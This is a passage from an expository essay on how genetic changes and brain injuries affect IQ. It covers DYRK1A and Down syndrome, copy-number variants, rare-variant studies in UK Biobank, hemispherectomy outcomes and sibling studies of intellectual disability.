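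A small delay of this kind can add up. Suppose a group of stem cells has time to double ten times while part of the brain is forming. If each doubling takes 5% longer, the cells get through only about 9.5 doublings, which leaves about 28% fewer cells. Real brain growth is more complicated, since stem cells also turn into neurons, but a modest change in dose can have a much larger effect by the end.

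Too little DYRK1A is also harmful. *DYRK1A, a Dosage-Sensitive Gene Involved in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* describes people who have only one working copy of the gene. The first two known patients had very small heads and severe intellectual disability, and did not speak. Later patients also had seizures, autism or heart defects. The brain therefore seems to need more than half but less than one and a half times the usual amount of this enzyme.

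### Looking for the genes responsible

If a person has an extra copy of only part of chromosome 21 but still has the typical features of Down syndrome, the genes behind those features probably lie in that part. Evidence from such people points to a band on the long arm of the chromosome that includes DYRK1A. But these people are rare and their extra segments differ in length, so researchers have relied heavily on mice, in which they can choose which segment to duplicate.

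The most widely used mouse model of Down syndrome, Ts65Dn, has a third copy of roughly 100 genes that correspond to genes on human chromosome 21, and these mice learn poorly. *Pharmacological correction of excitation/inhibition imbalance in Down syndrome mouse models* describes an experiment that crossed them with mice lacking one copy of a 33-gene segment, which includes the mouse version of DYRK1A. Offspring with the normal two copies of those 33 genes and three copies of the others learned normally. Mice with a third copy of only the 33 genes behaved abnormally in tests of exploration, object recognition and maze running.

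Learning also depends on a balance between excitation and inhibition. In three kinds of these mice, researchers could strengthen synapses in part of the hippocampus only after blocking receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory signal. The synapses could still change, but too much inhibition was preventing it.

Atas-Ozcan, Brault and colleagues (2021), in *Dyrk1a from Gene Function in Development and Physiology to Dosage Correction*, call DYRK1A the "one main driver". To test how much of the harm it causes, García-Cerro and colleagues bred Ts65Dn mice with two copies of Dyrk1a and three copies of the other triplicated genes. *Targeting trisomic treatments* reports that the males did somewhat better in a water maze, and that the growth of new neurons and the strengthening of synapses improved. But the mice still had trouble with movement, and their dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus,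 was still abnormal in volume and in the density of its mature neurons. So, at least in mice, DYRK1A causes some of the harm and other genes must cause the rest.

People with Down syndrome, like those with fragile X syndrome, have the usual parts of the brain, but in Down syndrome the frontal and temporal cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and brain stem are noticeably smaller than usual. The connections between neurons are also abnormal.

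### IQ in Down syndrome, from infancy to old age

Most adults with Down syndrome have IQs between 30 and 70, according to *Assessing general cognitive and adaptive abilities in adults with Down syndrome*, though some score higher or lower. *Capturing cognitive and behavioral variability among individuals with Down syndrome* gives a range from about 40, the lowest score many tests can give, to about 70. A few children score in the average range.

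Children with Down syndrome develop more slowly from the start, and their pace varies a good deal. *Development of Down Syndrome Research Over the Last Decades* gives a mean age of about 15 months for first babbling, with differences of 10 months between children. IQ often falls during childhood, usually without any loss of skills. IQ is relative to age, so a child who learns new words every year will still have a falling IQ if other children learn them faster.

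*Distinct neuroanatomical and neuropsychological features of Down syndrome* describes a study that followed people from childhood into early adulthood. Their vocabulary, comprehension, number skills and short-term memory declined after about the age of 20, but their ability to analyse visual patterns kept growing, with no decline for at least 30 years.

Later in life the main threat is dementia, which may affect as many as 90% of people with Down syndrome if they live long enough. Dosage probably explains much of this too. Chromosome 21 carries the gene for a protein that the body turns into amyloid, which builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. People who inherit an extra copy of that gene alone, without Down syndrome, also develop Alzheimer's disease early.

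### Why most trisomies never appear in living children

A third copy of a chromosome, or trisomy, is common at conception but rare at birth. *Trisomy 21 and Assisted Reproductive Technologies* attributes about half of all miscarriages to trisomies, most often of chromosomes 16, 21 and 22. Roper and Reeves (2006), in *Understanding the Basis for Down Syndrome Phenotypes*, report that some trisomies occur more often than trisomy 21 but almost always kill the embryo or fetus. Even with trisomy 21, up to 75% of fetuses diagnosed in the first trimester, and up to half of those diagnosed in the second, do not survive to term.

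Roper and Reeves think children with trisomy 21 survive mainly because the chromosome has so few genes. The other trisomies support this. Leaving aside the sex chromosomes, only trisomies 13 and 18 also regularly lead to live births, and most of those babies die within a year. Chromosomes 13, 18 and 21 have fewer protein-coding genes than any of the others. Chromosome 22 is only slightly longer than chromosome 21 but has about twice as many genes, and babies with a complete trisomy 22 almost never survive. Losing a whole chromosome is worse still, so nearly all the deletions doctors see in living patients are short.

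Doctors therefore see only the changes that a fetus can survive. An extra chromosome usually causes death before birth, and Down syndrome is one of the mildest outcomes. The need to survive until birth also helps explain why chromosomal disorders so often involve intellectual disability. A fetus can reach birth with a brain that will learn slowly, but not without a working placenta or circulation, so impaired learning is among the effects that doctors see in children with these disorders.

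The sex chromosomes look like an exception. Most people with an extra one (XXX, XXY or XYY) have an IQ in the ordinary range, even though the X chromosome has roughly 800 protein-coding genes, more than three times as many as chromosome 21. Estimates of the average loss vary, but most fall between 10 and 20 points. Dosage probably explains this too, because the extra DNA does much less harm when cells do not use most of it. Cells silence an extra X much as they silence a female's second one, although a minority of its genes stay active, and the Y chromosome has few genes to begin with.

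### Smaller deletions and duplications

Some short stretches of DNA are repeatedly lost in unrelated families. Each of these stretches lies between two long, nearly identical sequences. When a pair of chromosomes lines up to exchange pieces before an egg or sperm forms, the sequence on one side of the stretch can line up with the sequence from the other side on the partner chromosome. If the chromosomes exchange pieces there, one loses the stretch and the other gains a second copy. This is why unrelated people have almost exactly the same deletion, and why a matching duplication usually exists as well.

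Geneticists name these changes by position. In 16p11.2, for example, 16 is the chromosome, p is its short arm (q is the long arm) and 11.2 is a band on that arm.

| Change | Genes | Typical IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chromosome 21 (Down syndrome) | About 230 | Mostly 30–70 |
| 7q11.23 deletion (Williams syndrome) | About 25 | Average about 55–65 |
| 7q11.23 duplication | The same | Low average, roughly 80–89 |
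| 16p11.2 deletion | 29 | Averages of 71 to 86 in different groups |
| 16p11.2 duplication | The same | Below average, and more variable than with the deletion |
| 22q11.2 deletion | 30–40 | Average about 70 |

The genes that are missing in Williams syndrome cause different problems when they are duplicated. Children with Williams syndrome often speak fairly well for their overall level but find it very hard to copy a pattern of blocks, whereas people with the duplication tend to have most trouble with speech. *A review of the cognitive impact of neurodevelopmental and neuropsychiatric associated copy number variants* (Molloy, Quigley and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of the duplication by Mervis and colleagues, in which the typical score of the 63 children was in the low average range and the 12 adults had average overall IQs. The adults may have scored higher because of how they were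 recruited, rather than because people grow out of the problem. The children came from clinics, where people with mild difficulties seldom go, while the researchers found the adults by testing relatives of people who already had a diagnosis.

How researchers find people also affects the figures for 16p11.2. In *Evaluation of 100 Dutch cases with 16p11.2 deletion and duplication syndromes*, the 33 people with the typical deletion who had taken an IQ test averaged 84, and 18% had an intellectual disability. The 24 children in *Developmental milestones and cognitive trajectories in school-aged children with 16p11.2 deletion* averaged 71, and those who were retested scored lower the second time.

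A deletion generally does more harm than the matching duplication, as Molloy and colleagues found in most of the studies they reviewed. This may be partly because losing one of two copies halves the dose, while gaining a third raises it by only half. But this is not a firm rule. *A Genetics-First Approach to Dissecting the Heterogeneity of Autism* compared 547 people with deletions or duplications at 16p11.2 or 22q11.2. At 22q11.2, people with the deletion had lower IQs than those with the duplication, but at 16p11.2, people with the duplication had lower IQs. Other comparisons at 16p11.2 have found the opposite or no difference.

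The 22q11.2 deletion affects one person in every 2,000 to 6,000, according to *A higher rare CNV burden in the genetic background*. It often causes heart defects, and it raises the risk of schizophrenia about 25-fold. *Neurodevelopmental Trajectories and Psychiatric Morbidity* reports that about 45% of people with the deletion have an intellectual disability. IQs across the whole group range from about 40 to about 120, with a few people at each extreme. All of them lack roughly the same 30 to 40 genes, so something else must account for the 80-point range.

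### Comparing carriers with their parents

Moreno-De-Luca, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Parental Cognitive, Behavioral, and Motor Profiles in Clinical Variability*, studied 56 people with a 16p11.2 deletion that neither parent had. They tested the carriers, their parents and, where possible, a brother or sister. The average IQ was 112 for the parents, 106 for the siblings and 86 for the carriers. Carriers with higher-scoring parents still tended to score higher themselves, with a correlation of 0.42, which is within the range for ordinary families.

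On average the carriers were about 26 points below their parents, but not all of that is due to the deletion. The siblings without it were also below their parents, about halfway between them and the population mean of 100. This is regression to the mean, which happens in every family because parents with unusually high scores usually have children who score closer to average. A rough estimate for a child without the deletion is therefore:

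expected IQ = 100 + 0.5 × (parents' average − 100)

Among the carriers, each extra point in the parents' average went with about 0.38 of a point in the child. A line with that slope through the group averages gives:

expected IQ = 86 + 0.38 × (parents' average − 112)

Here is what the two formulas predict for three families:

| Parents' average IQ | Child without the deletion | Child with the deletion | Difference |
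|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 97 | 79 | 18 |
| 112 | 106 | 86 | 20 |
| 130 | 115 | 93 | 22 |

The gap between carriers and their parents grows from 15 points in the first family to 37 in the last. But the gap between a carrier's score and the score expected for a child of the same parents without the deletion stays at about 20 points. (With so few families, the differences between 18, 20 and 22 are not meaningful.) The deletion seems to subtract a fairly fixed amount from the intelligence a child would otherwise have inherited.

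The same deletion can therefore lead to different diagnoses. Carriers' IQs vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of about 14 or 15 points, so a child with the deletion would have roughly a one in four chance of an IQ below 70 in the first family and roughly one in twenty in the last. Most carriers do not have an intellectual disability, so doctors might say that the deletion has low penetrance. Moreno-De-Luca and colleagues object to this description because a carrier with an IQ of 93 who would otherwise have had one of 115 has lost as much as someone whose score fell below 70.

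The pattern also holds for the 22q11.2 deletion. Fiksinski, Heung and colleagues (2022), in *Within-family influences on dimensional neurobehavioral traits in a high-risk genetic model*, tested 82 adults with a new deletion and 148 of their parents, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the scores of carriers and their parents. Carriers without a psychotic illness scored 1.93 SD, or 29 points, below their parents. Those with schizophrenia scored about 12 points lower than that. The deletion lowered scores by about 22 points on verbal tests and 31 on tests that mostly use shapes and patterns.

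*The importance of intrafamilial cognitive phenotyping by the case of 22q11.2 deletion*, by Pelgrims, Hannes and colleagues, compared 50 adults who had new deletions with their parents. The lower a carrier's IQ was, the larger the gap between carrier and parents (r = −0.68). This pattern could appear even if the deletion lowered every carrier's IQ by the same amount, because the gap is calculated from the carrier's IQ, and anything that lowers that IQ also widens the gap. Families without the deletion would show much the same pattern. If children's IQs have an SD of 15, parents' averages have an SD of 11 and the correlation between them is 0.5, the correlation between a child's IQ and the gap is about −0.7.

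### Genes or upbringing

Parents provide both genes and a home, so a correlation between their IQ and their child's cannot separate the effects of the two. *Parental Education Predicts Longitudinal IQ Trajectories in 22q11.2 Deletion Syndrome* has the same problem, since educated parents may give their children both helpful genetic variants and more support with learning.

A study by Davies and colleagues, cited by Fiksinski and colleagues, provides direct evidence for the genetic part. It used a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many common variants. Researchers had estimated those effects in the general population, yet the score also predicted cognitive ability among people with the 22q11.2 deletion. The variants that cause small differences in cognitive ability between other people evidently also affect it in people who have only one copy of 30 to 40 genes.

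These family studies leave out people who inherited the deletion from a parent, because results from such families are harder to interpret. *Influence of Parent-of-Origin on Intellectual Outcomes in the Chromosome 22q11.2 Deletion Syndrome* looked at 535 people with IQs of at least 50. The median IQ was 77 for those with a new deletion and 67 for those who had inherited it. The deletion is the same in both groups, so the 10-point difference probably comes from other genes and the home environment. People tend to have children with partners of similar ability, and a parent with the deletion may find it harder to support a child's learning.

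Children with larger chromosomal changes also still resemble their parents. Moreno-De-Luca and colleagues cite studies of Turner syndrome, in which a girl has only one X chromosome. These girls are usually 2 to 4 SD shorter than expected, but taller parents still have taller daughters. In a 1976 study by Fraser and Sadovnick, children with Down syndrome who grew up at home had an average IQ deficit of 3.17 SD, or about 48 points. Their IQs still correlated at 0.50 with their fathers' and 0.42 with their mothers', about as strongly as in families without the syndrome.

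## How much harm does a small genetic change usually do?

Doctors noticed phenylketonuria, fragile X syndrome and Down syndrome because the people who have them are clearly affected. People don't go to a doctor because of a variant that lowers IQ by three points, so the well-known disorders are a biased sample of what genetic changes do. Researchers can get a fairer picture by reading the DNA of large numbers of people in the general population and comparing it with their cognitive test scores.

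### Two hundred faulty gene copies in a healthy person

UK Biobank, a British health study, recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. Backman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exome sequencing and analysis of 454,787 UK Biobank participants*, read the protein-coding part of these volunteers' DNA and counted the variants in each person:

| Kind of variant | Median per person |
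|---|---|
| Changes a letter but not the protein | 10,273 |
| Swaps one building block of a protein for another (missense) | 9,292 |
| Missense, and probably harmful according to five prediction programs | 121 |
| Probably stops a gene copy from working (loss of function) | 214 |

Most of the 214 variants are frameshifts (a median of 90) and early stops (52). A reasonably healthy volunteer has more than 200 variants that look as if they should disable a copy of a gene.

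These variants do so little harm partly because the second copy of the gene usually makes enough protein. Some are also less disruptive than predicted. Cells can make several versions of a protein from one gene, and Backman and colleagues counted a variant if it would disrupt any of them, even one that the body hardly uses. Many of these variants are also common, and selection would have removed them if they did serious damage.

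People carry far fewer loss-of-function variants when the common ones are excluded. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test for loss of function in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, and kept only variants with at most five copies in the whole Biobank sample. Participants of European ancestry had an average of 1.78 of these variants. Only 15.8% of those with enough test scores to analyse had one in a constrained gene, where a loss is most likely to matter.

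Still, many genes can cause a disorder. By 2023 the Developmental Disorder Genotype-Phenotype Database listed 2,020 confirmed or probable ones, roughly a tenth of all protein-coding genes. Some affect other organs more than the brain, and many cause a disorder only when both copies are faulty. New (de novo) variants account for a large share of the severe cases. The Deciphering Developmental Disorders study, which sequenced children in Britain and Ireland whose severe disorders had no known cause, estimated in 2017 that 42% of these children had a harmful de novo variant in a protein-coding gene.

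### Eight genes that lower scores in the general population

Some variants should have moderate effects, between the harmless ones and those that cause severe disorders. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) looked for them among UK Biobank participants, using years of schooling, reaction time, and the score on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. For each gene with at least ten carriers of a rare loss-of-function variant, the study compared the carriers with everyone else, adjusting for age, sex and ancestry.

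This comparison included up to 397,434 people of European ancestry and, for schooling, 15,782 genes. With so many genes, a few will show a difference by chance, so Chen and colleagues accepted a gene only if chance would produce so large a difference at most about three or four times in a million. Eight genes met this threshold.

Multiplying an effect in standard deviations (SDs) by 15 converts it to IQ points. For the gene KDM5B, the loss in reasoning is 0.547 SDs, or about 8 IQ points.

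| Gene | Reasoning (SD) | In IQ points | Carriers who took the reasoning test | Schooling (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC3H2 | −1.13 | −17 | 16 | −0.34 |
| CACNA1A | −0.82 | −12 | 29 | −0.21 |
| ANKRD12 | −0.69 | −10 | 53 | −0.31 |
| ADGRB2 | −0.62 | −9 | 25 | −0.66 |
| KDM5B | −0.55 | −8 | 79 | −0.31 |
| GIGYF1 | −0.49 | −7 | 41 | −0.49 |
| BCAS3 | −0.36 | −5 | 34 | −0.42 |
| SLC8A1 | Too few carriers | – | 4 | −0.99 |

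The figures at the top of the table are the least certain. RC3H2 had only 16 carriers, so the loss could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 24 points. The estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low, because a gene with so few carriers can pass a strict test only if its estimated effect happens to be large.

A Finnish study of 1,097 people with intellectual disability and 11,774 without provides some independent support for the eight genes as a group. People with a loss-of-function variant in one of the eight had about five times the odds of intellectual or developmental disability. The study included too few carriers to confirm the genes individually.

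KDM5B, the most instructive of the eight genes, encodes an enzyme that removes chemical tags from the proteins that DNA winds around, and so affects which genes are active. Two faulty copies cause a recessive form of intellectual disability. Roughly one Biobank participant in 1,900 has one faulty copy. On average, these people reason less well, react more slowly and have about a year and a half less schooling, although the usual account of recessive inheritance predicts that one faulty copy has no effect. Three of them carried a variant already known to cause the recessive disorder, and none of the three had a record of intellectual disability.

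Chen and colleagues found the same gradation in mice. Mice with one working copy of the gene remembered the location of a goal in a maze less well than ordinary mice, and mice with no working copy did worse still. So the gene has a graded effect, much as lower IQ goes with less FMRP in fragile X syndrome, and "recessive" describes only the part of that effect severe enough to be diagnosed.

Even a moderate effect of this kind is far larger than that of a common variant. A typical common variant linked to schooling changes it by 1.4 weeks per copy, while one faulty copy of KDM5B is associated with a loss more than fifty times as large.

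### An average loss of one point

The eight genes stood out from thousands of others, so we can infer little from them about the typical gene. Fenner and colleagues averaged over all 3,162 constrained genes outside the sex chromosomes. They left out anyone diagnosed with schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability, and combined four short tests of memory, speed and attention into one measure of general cognitive ability, which was available for 75,188 people of European ancestry.

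Each rare loss-of-function variant in a constrained gene was associated with a score 0.071 SD lower, or about 1 IQ point. Each rare missense variant that a prediction program rated as harmful was associated with a score 0.040 SD lower, or 0.6 of a point. DNA changes that don't alter the protein had no effect, which is reassuring because an effect would have pointed to a flaw in the method. Loss-of-function variants in unconstrained genes had no detectable effect either.

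The average loss of one point is probably spread unevenly, with most carriers losing little or nothing and a few losing much more, because not every constrained gene matters for thinking. For example, the average would be about the same if nine carriers in ten lost nothing and the tenth lost 11 points. When Fenner and colleagues looked only at 29 genes that earlier work had linked to schizophrenia, the loss from a loss-of-function variant rose to 0.27 SD, about 4 points.

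The great majority of genetic variants have no measurable effect on IQ. Rare loss-of-function variants in constrained genes lower it by one point on average, and those in a few genes lower it by 5 to 15. The severe disorders are at the extreme end of this range, where a small number of changes lower IQ by 50 points or more.

### Deletions and duplications across the genome

Copy-number variants allow a similar survey of what happens when people have fewer or more copies of a gene than usual. Most are too rare to study one by one, so Kumar, Kazem and colleagues pooled them in *Mirror effect of genomic deletions and duplications on cognitive ability* (2025). They had cognitive scores for 258,292 people from six studies, 238,176 of them from UK Biobank, and looked for deletions and duplications longer than 50,000 DNA letters. About 8% of people had one that contained at least one whole gene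 from a list of 13,678 active in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

They then divided the cortex into 180 regions and, for each region, made a set of the genes that are unusually active there. For each set, they estimated separately how much a person's score changes when a deletion removes genes in the set and when a duplication adds extra copies of them.

Deletions lowered scores significantly in 128 of the 180 gene sets, and duplications did so in 112. Researchers have linked at least one duplication to higher scores, but the general tendency is downward. About 41% of the sets were sensitive to both kinds of change, and 51% to only one. Deletions had the largest effects, up to 0.12 SD (nearly 2 IQ points), when they involved genes most active in regions for movement and the senses. Duplications had the largest effects, up to 0.06 SD, when they involved genes most active in association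 regions, which combine information from elsewhere in the cortex.

The average gene belongs to 52 of the 180 sets, so the sets overlap heavily, and these counts do not mean that 128 out of every 180 genes lower intelligence when deleted. A set can also have a small effect that misses the threshold for significance. The difference between deletions and duplications is probably real, though. Cortical regions with larger effects for deletions tended to have smaller effects for duplications (r = −0.37), and the pattern reappeared when Kumar and colleagues used gene activity data from two other databases.

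Many genes seem to tolerate a large change in copy number in one direction but only a small change in the other. Not every gene is like DYRK1A, which does harm with either one copy or three.

### Older volunteers and two-minute tests

The reasoning test in UK Biobank has 13 questions and lasts two minutes. People who took it in person scored about 6 on average, with an SD of about 2. The KDM5B effect of 0.55 SD is therefore little more than one question.

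A short test also makes effects look smaller than they are, because luck adds to the spread of the scores and each effect is a fraction of that spread:

observed effect in SD = true effect in SD × √(share of the variation that is not luck)

If two-thirds of the variation in reasoning scores reflects real differences between people, the true effect of KDM5B would be the measured 0.55 SD divided by the square root of two-thirds (0.82). That is 0.67 SD, or 10 points instead of 8.

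The choice of participants probably biases the figures in the same direction. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and better educated than the British population, and people with severe intellectual disability are almost absent. Fenner and colleagues also cite evidence that people with loss-of-function variants in constrained genes are less likely to complete the cognitive tests. A variant that disables half its carriers and does not affect the rest would look nearly harmless in such a sample, because most of the carriers who took the tests would be unaffected.

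Age also complicates the results, because some people's scores have started to fall by 60, and a variant might affect that decline rather than brain development. A British birth cohort avoids this problem because it tested its members as children. Nearly all the findings also come from people of European ancestry, because the other groups in UK Biobank are too small to show effects of this size.

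Years of schooling are a rather indirect measure of ability, because they also depend on money, health, encouragement and temperament. The genetic correlation between schooling and adult cognitive function is about 0.66. Changes in CACNA1A are associated with a loss of 0.82 SD in reasoning but only 0.21 SD in schooling. SLC8A1 is on the list of eight genes because of schooling alone, and nobody yet knows whether it affects reasoning.

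### Why carriers of the same variant differ so much

Faults in the same gene often differ from person to person. Variants in CACNA1A, which encodes part of a channel that lets calcium into neurons, may weaken the channel or make it overactive, causing conditions that include epilepsy, migraine with temporary paralysis, and problems with balance. In Chen and colleagues' data, the gene's link with severe developmental disorders came mainly from missense variants, while its link with poorer reasoning in the general population came mainly from loss-of-function variants. An altered protein can be worse than a missing one because it may interfere with the healthy protein made from the other copy of the gene.

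But carriers of the same variant also differ from one another, and for most moderate variants, ordinary variation in IQ is enough to explain this. Suppose that a faulty copy of KDM5B lowers everyone's IQ by 8 points. Carriers would then have a mean IQ of 92 with the usual SD of 15. About 30% of them would still score above 100, and about 7% would score below 70, three times the usual proportion. As with the 16p11.2 deletion, few carriers would be diagnosed even though the variant lowered every carrier's IQ.

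This calculation assumes that the effects of the rare variant and the rest of the genome add up. Chen and colleagues tested the assumption with a polygenic score for cognitive function. A score one SD above average was associated with 0.12 SD more schooling, and a loss-of-function variant in a constrained gene with 0.10 SD less. The two effects were independent, so a score about 0.8 SD above average roughly offsets the average rare variant's effect on schooling.

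Schmilovich, Bourque and colleagues (2024), in *Copy-number variants and polygenic risk for intelligence confer risk for autism*, studied deletions and duplications (copy-number variants) in 169,804 people from the general population and 8,426 with autism. They also found that the effects of these variants and of the polygenic score on cognitive ability were largely additive. This fits the results of family studies that compared carriers of the 16p11.2 deletion with their parents.

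Some people also have more than one rare harmful variant. Fenner and colleagues found that scores fell further as the number of these variants in constrained genes rose. Illness, schooling and chance events in brain development must account for much of the remaining variation, since even identical twins get different scores.

### Removing half of the cortex

Surgeons have in effect tested whether losing a large part of the brain does far more harm than a single altered letter of DNA can. Some children have such severe epilepsy in one half of the brain that the best treatment is to remove that half or cut its connections.

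Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, followed children who had the operation at Johns Hopkins Hospital at an average age of seven. In nearly all of them the surgeons had taken out the cortex of one hemisphere. Five years later, on average, 65% had no seizures. Their IQs depended heavily on the disease that had made the operation necessary:

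| Cause of the epilepsy | Mean IQ at follow-up | Children tested before and after | Mean IQ before | Mean IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome | 72.8 | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Stroke or malformed blood vessels | 78.3 | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia | 37.0 | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |

Rasmussen syndrome inflames one hemisphere, usually after several years of normal development. In cortical dysplasia, the cortex forms abnormally before birth, and the hemisphere that remains after surgery may be abnormal too. Children in the two groups lost about the same amount of tissue, but their IQs differed by 36 points.

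The operation itself changed most children's scores little. Of the 53 children tested before and after, 34 moved by less than 15 points, 11 fell by more and 8 rose by more. The tissue that surgeons removed was already diseased and causing seizures, and many of its functions may have moved to the other side or been lost years earlier, so these results don't show that losing a healthy hemisphere would be harmless. Among the children with Rasmussen syndrome, those who lost the left hemisphere had worse language than those who lost the right, but this difference existed before surgery.

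A larger and more recent group did less well overall. *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort* (Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues, 2025) covers 296 children whose surgeons had disconnected one hemisphere, mostly leaving it in place. Scores were above 85 in 11% of them, from 70 to 84 in 16%, from 55 to 69 in 22%, and below 55 in 51%. There were no scores from before surgery, so the effect of the operation cannot be separated from that of the disease. Children did worse if scans showed abnormalities in the other hemisphere, and better if their epilepsy had begun later.

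At the upper end, *Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals with Only One Intact Cerebral Hemisphere* describes three adults who had lost the function of the right hemisphere. Their mean IQ was 94, and all three had finished high school. They are a selected group, so we can't infer the usual outcome from them, but they show that one hemisphere can be enough for ordinary intelligence.

IQ tends to rise slightly after smaller operations for epilepsy. *IQ changes after pediatric epilepsy surgery* pooled 57 studies with 2,593 patients and found a mean gain of 2.5 points. The gain was 5.6 points in children whose seizures stopped and close to zero in the others, so the seizures had probably been doing more harm than removing the tissue did.

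### Strokes around the time of birth

A stroke destroys tissue that was healthy until then, so it is a better test of what losing tissue does. *School-age outcomes of children after perinatal brain injury* (Rees, Callan and colleagues, 2023) combined five studies of children who had a stroke around birth. At school age, their IQs were 24 points lower than those of children without a brain injury, though the gap varied a great deal between studies.

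Other studies found smaller deficits. *From brain injury to classroom* (Tarantino, Proietti Checchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Westmacott and colleagues in which the mean IQ was 92 after a stroke around birth, 95 after one between the ages of one month and five years, and 97 after one between 6 and 16. These means are only 3 to 8 points below the population average of 100. The studies probably disagree partly because of their comparison groups, since healthy children who volunteer as controls often score above 100. In one study that Rees and colleagues reviewed, the mean verbal IQ was 108 for the controls and 84 for the children with strokes, so 8 points of the 24-point gap came from the controls scoring above the population average.

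*The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* (Heimgärtner, Gschaidmeier and colleagues, 2024) reports the volume of damage on brain scans and each person's score on a non-verbal intelligence test. A ten-year-old girl had the most damage, 221 cubic centimetres, which would fill more than a third of a typical hemisphere. Her score was almost exactly the average for everyone in the study, including 33 people who had not had a stroke. A young woman with just over 1 cubic centimetre of damage scored 0.8 standard deviations below that average.

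Among the 21 people with a stroke around birth and a measured stroke volume, the correlation between volume and non-verbal score, calculated from the individual figures, is about −0.35. Larger strokes tended to go with lower scores, but volume accounts for only about an eighth of the variation, and in such a small group even that could be due to chance. The true relation may be somewhat stronger, because Heimgärtner and colleagues excluded anyone with an IQ below 70. Tarantino and colleagues also cite work by Anderson and colleagues in which children with more extensive damage, especially to both the cortex and the structures beneath it, had lower IQs.

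### Letters, tissue and ability

Set beside the disorders of the earlier sections, these results make a strange list:

| Change | DNA letters added, lost or altered | Brain tissue removed | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-letter change in FMR1 (one boy) | 1 | None | 40 |
| 16p11.2 deletion | About 600,000 | None | About 20 points below expectation |
| Extra chromosome 21 | About 45 million | None | About 50 points below average |
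| Extra X chromosome | About 155 million | None | Mostly 10–20 points below average |
| Surgery for Rasmussen syndrome | None | Cortex of one hemisphere | 76 on average, from 81 before |

The size of a genetic change is a poor guide to how much it lowers IQ. An extra X chromosome adds more than three times as many DNA letters as an extra chromosome 21 but lowers IQ less than half as much. One deletion of 600,000 letters leaves most carriers without an intellectual disability, while a one-letter change in FMR1 left one boy with an IQ of 40. The amount of brain tissue is not a much better guide. Children with Rasmussen syndrome who have lost half of their cortex have an average IQ in the 70s. Most males with fragile X syndrome score much lower, even though they aren't missing any region of the brain.

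The change's effect on the remaining cells matters more. A stroke or an operation destroys some circuits and leaves others, which can take over part of the work, especially in a young child. When a protein such as FMRP is missing, it is missing on both sides of the brain from the start of development, so no unaffected region can compensate. Cortical dysplasia may be so damaging for a similar reason, if the surviving hemisphere also formed abnormally.

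The number of DNA letters changed and the volume of brain tissue lost are both poor predictors of how much ability a person loses. The physical similarity of human brains, which the narrow-range argument starts from, is therefore poor evidence that two people differ little in performance.

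## Is severe disability the bottom end of the ordinary range?

In some families, one gene accounts for the difference between an IQ of 40 and an IQ of 100. If the difference between an IQ of 90 and an IQ of 120 has similar causes, these disorders are a more extreme form of ordinary variation, and studying them can help explain it. If severe disability has separate causes, studying the disorders can show how brain development goes wrong but explains little about why most people's IQs differ.

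### Penrose's proposal

In 1938 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose published a survey of 1,280 people with what doctors then called "mental defect". He proposed that most intellectual disability has the same causes as ordinary differences in intelligence, but that severe disability does not. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* recounts that Penrose found a complex mix of genetic and environmental causes, whereas eugenicists had presumed that such disability was simply inherited. It also describes his argument that the practical aim of genetics should be to treat and prevent disease.

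The number of cases supports him. If IQs followed the bell curve exactly, about seven people in a million would score below 35. In *The origins of intellectual disability*, Plomin (2022) describes a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues of more than four million people in Sweden, of whom 0.9% had a diagnosis of intellectual disability. About a tenth of these had severe or profound disability, or roughly 900 people in a million. Tests are unreliable at this level and diagnosis also depends on everyday functioning, but neither fact can easily explain a number more than a hundred times higher than the curve predicts. Something other than the ordinary spread of ability must be causing most of these cases.

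### A million pairs of siblings

Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues (2016, *Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum*) tested both parts of the proposal using the intelligence tests that Sweden and Israel gave to young people called up for military service. Their data included 400,426 pairs of brothers in Sweden and 610,391 pairs of siblings in Israel.

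Their method relies on regression to the mean. If a boy scores very low because of many common variants and a difficult home, his brother shares about half of those variants and most of that home, and will probably score below average too. If the boy scores very low because of a new variant or a lack of oxygen at birth, his brother has no particular reason to score low. The siblings' average therefore shows how much of the cause runs in families:

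familiality = (population mean − siblings' mean) / (population mean − mean of the low-scoring group)

The armies' scores ran from 1 to 9, with a mean of about 5 and an SD of about 2. Reichenberg and colleagues treated a score of 1, roughly the lowest 3%, as mild disability. For Sweden, the formula gives (5.10 − 3.31) / (5.10 − 1), or about 0.44, close to the published 0.43. People with severe disability did not take the test, so the researchers used medical records of the diagnosis to identify their siblings.

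| Sibling's condition | Country | Pairs of brothers | Mean score of the other brother | Population mean | Familiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disability | Sweden | 12,431 | 3.31 | 5.10 | 0.43 |
| Mild disability | Israel | 6,800 | 3.36 | 5.49 | 0.47 |
| Severe disability | Sweden | 400 | 5.17 | 5.10 | −0.01 |
| Severe disability | Israel | 297 | 4.90 | 5.49 | 0.13 |

On the IQ scale, the brothers of men with mild disability averaged about 85, while the brothers of people with severe disability averaged about 100 in Sweden and 95 in Israel. If severe disability were the bottom end of the ordinary range, the second group should have scored much lower than the first. Someone with an IQ of 35 is 65 points below the mean, and a familiality of 0.45 would put his brother about 29 points below it, at 71.

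The Israeli brothers scored between 4 and 5 IQ points below average, and with 297 pairs a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Reichenberg and colleagues describe the brothers as indistinguishable from the population in both countries, but this is true only of Sweden. Some severe disability in Israel may have had causes that also lowered siblings' scores, though the gap is only about a sixth of what we would expect if severe disability were the bottom end of the ordinary range.

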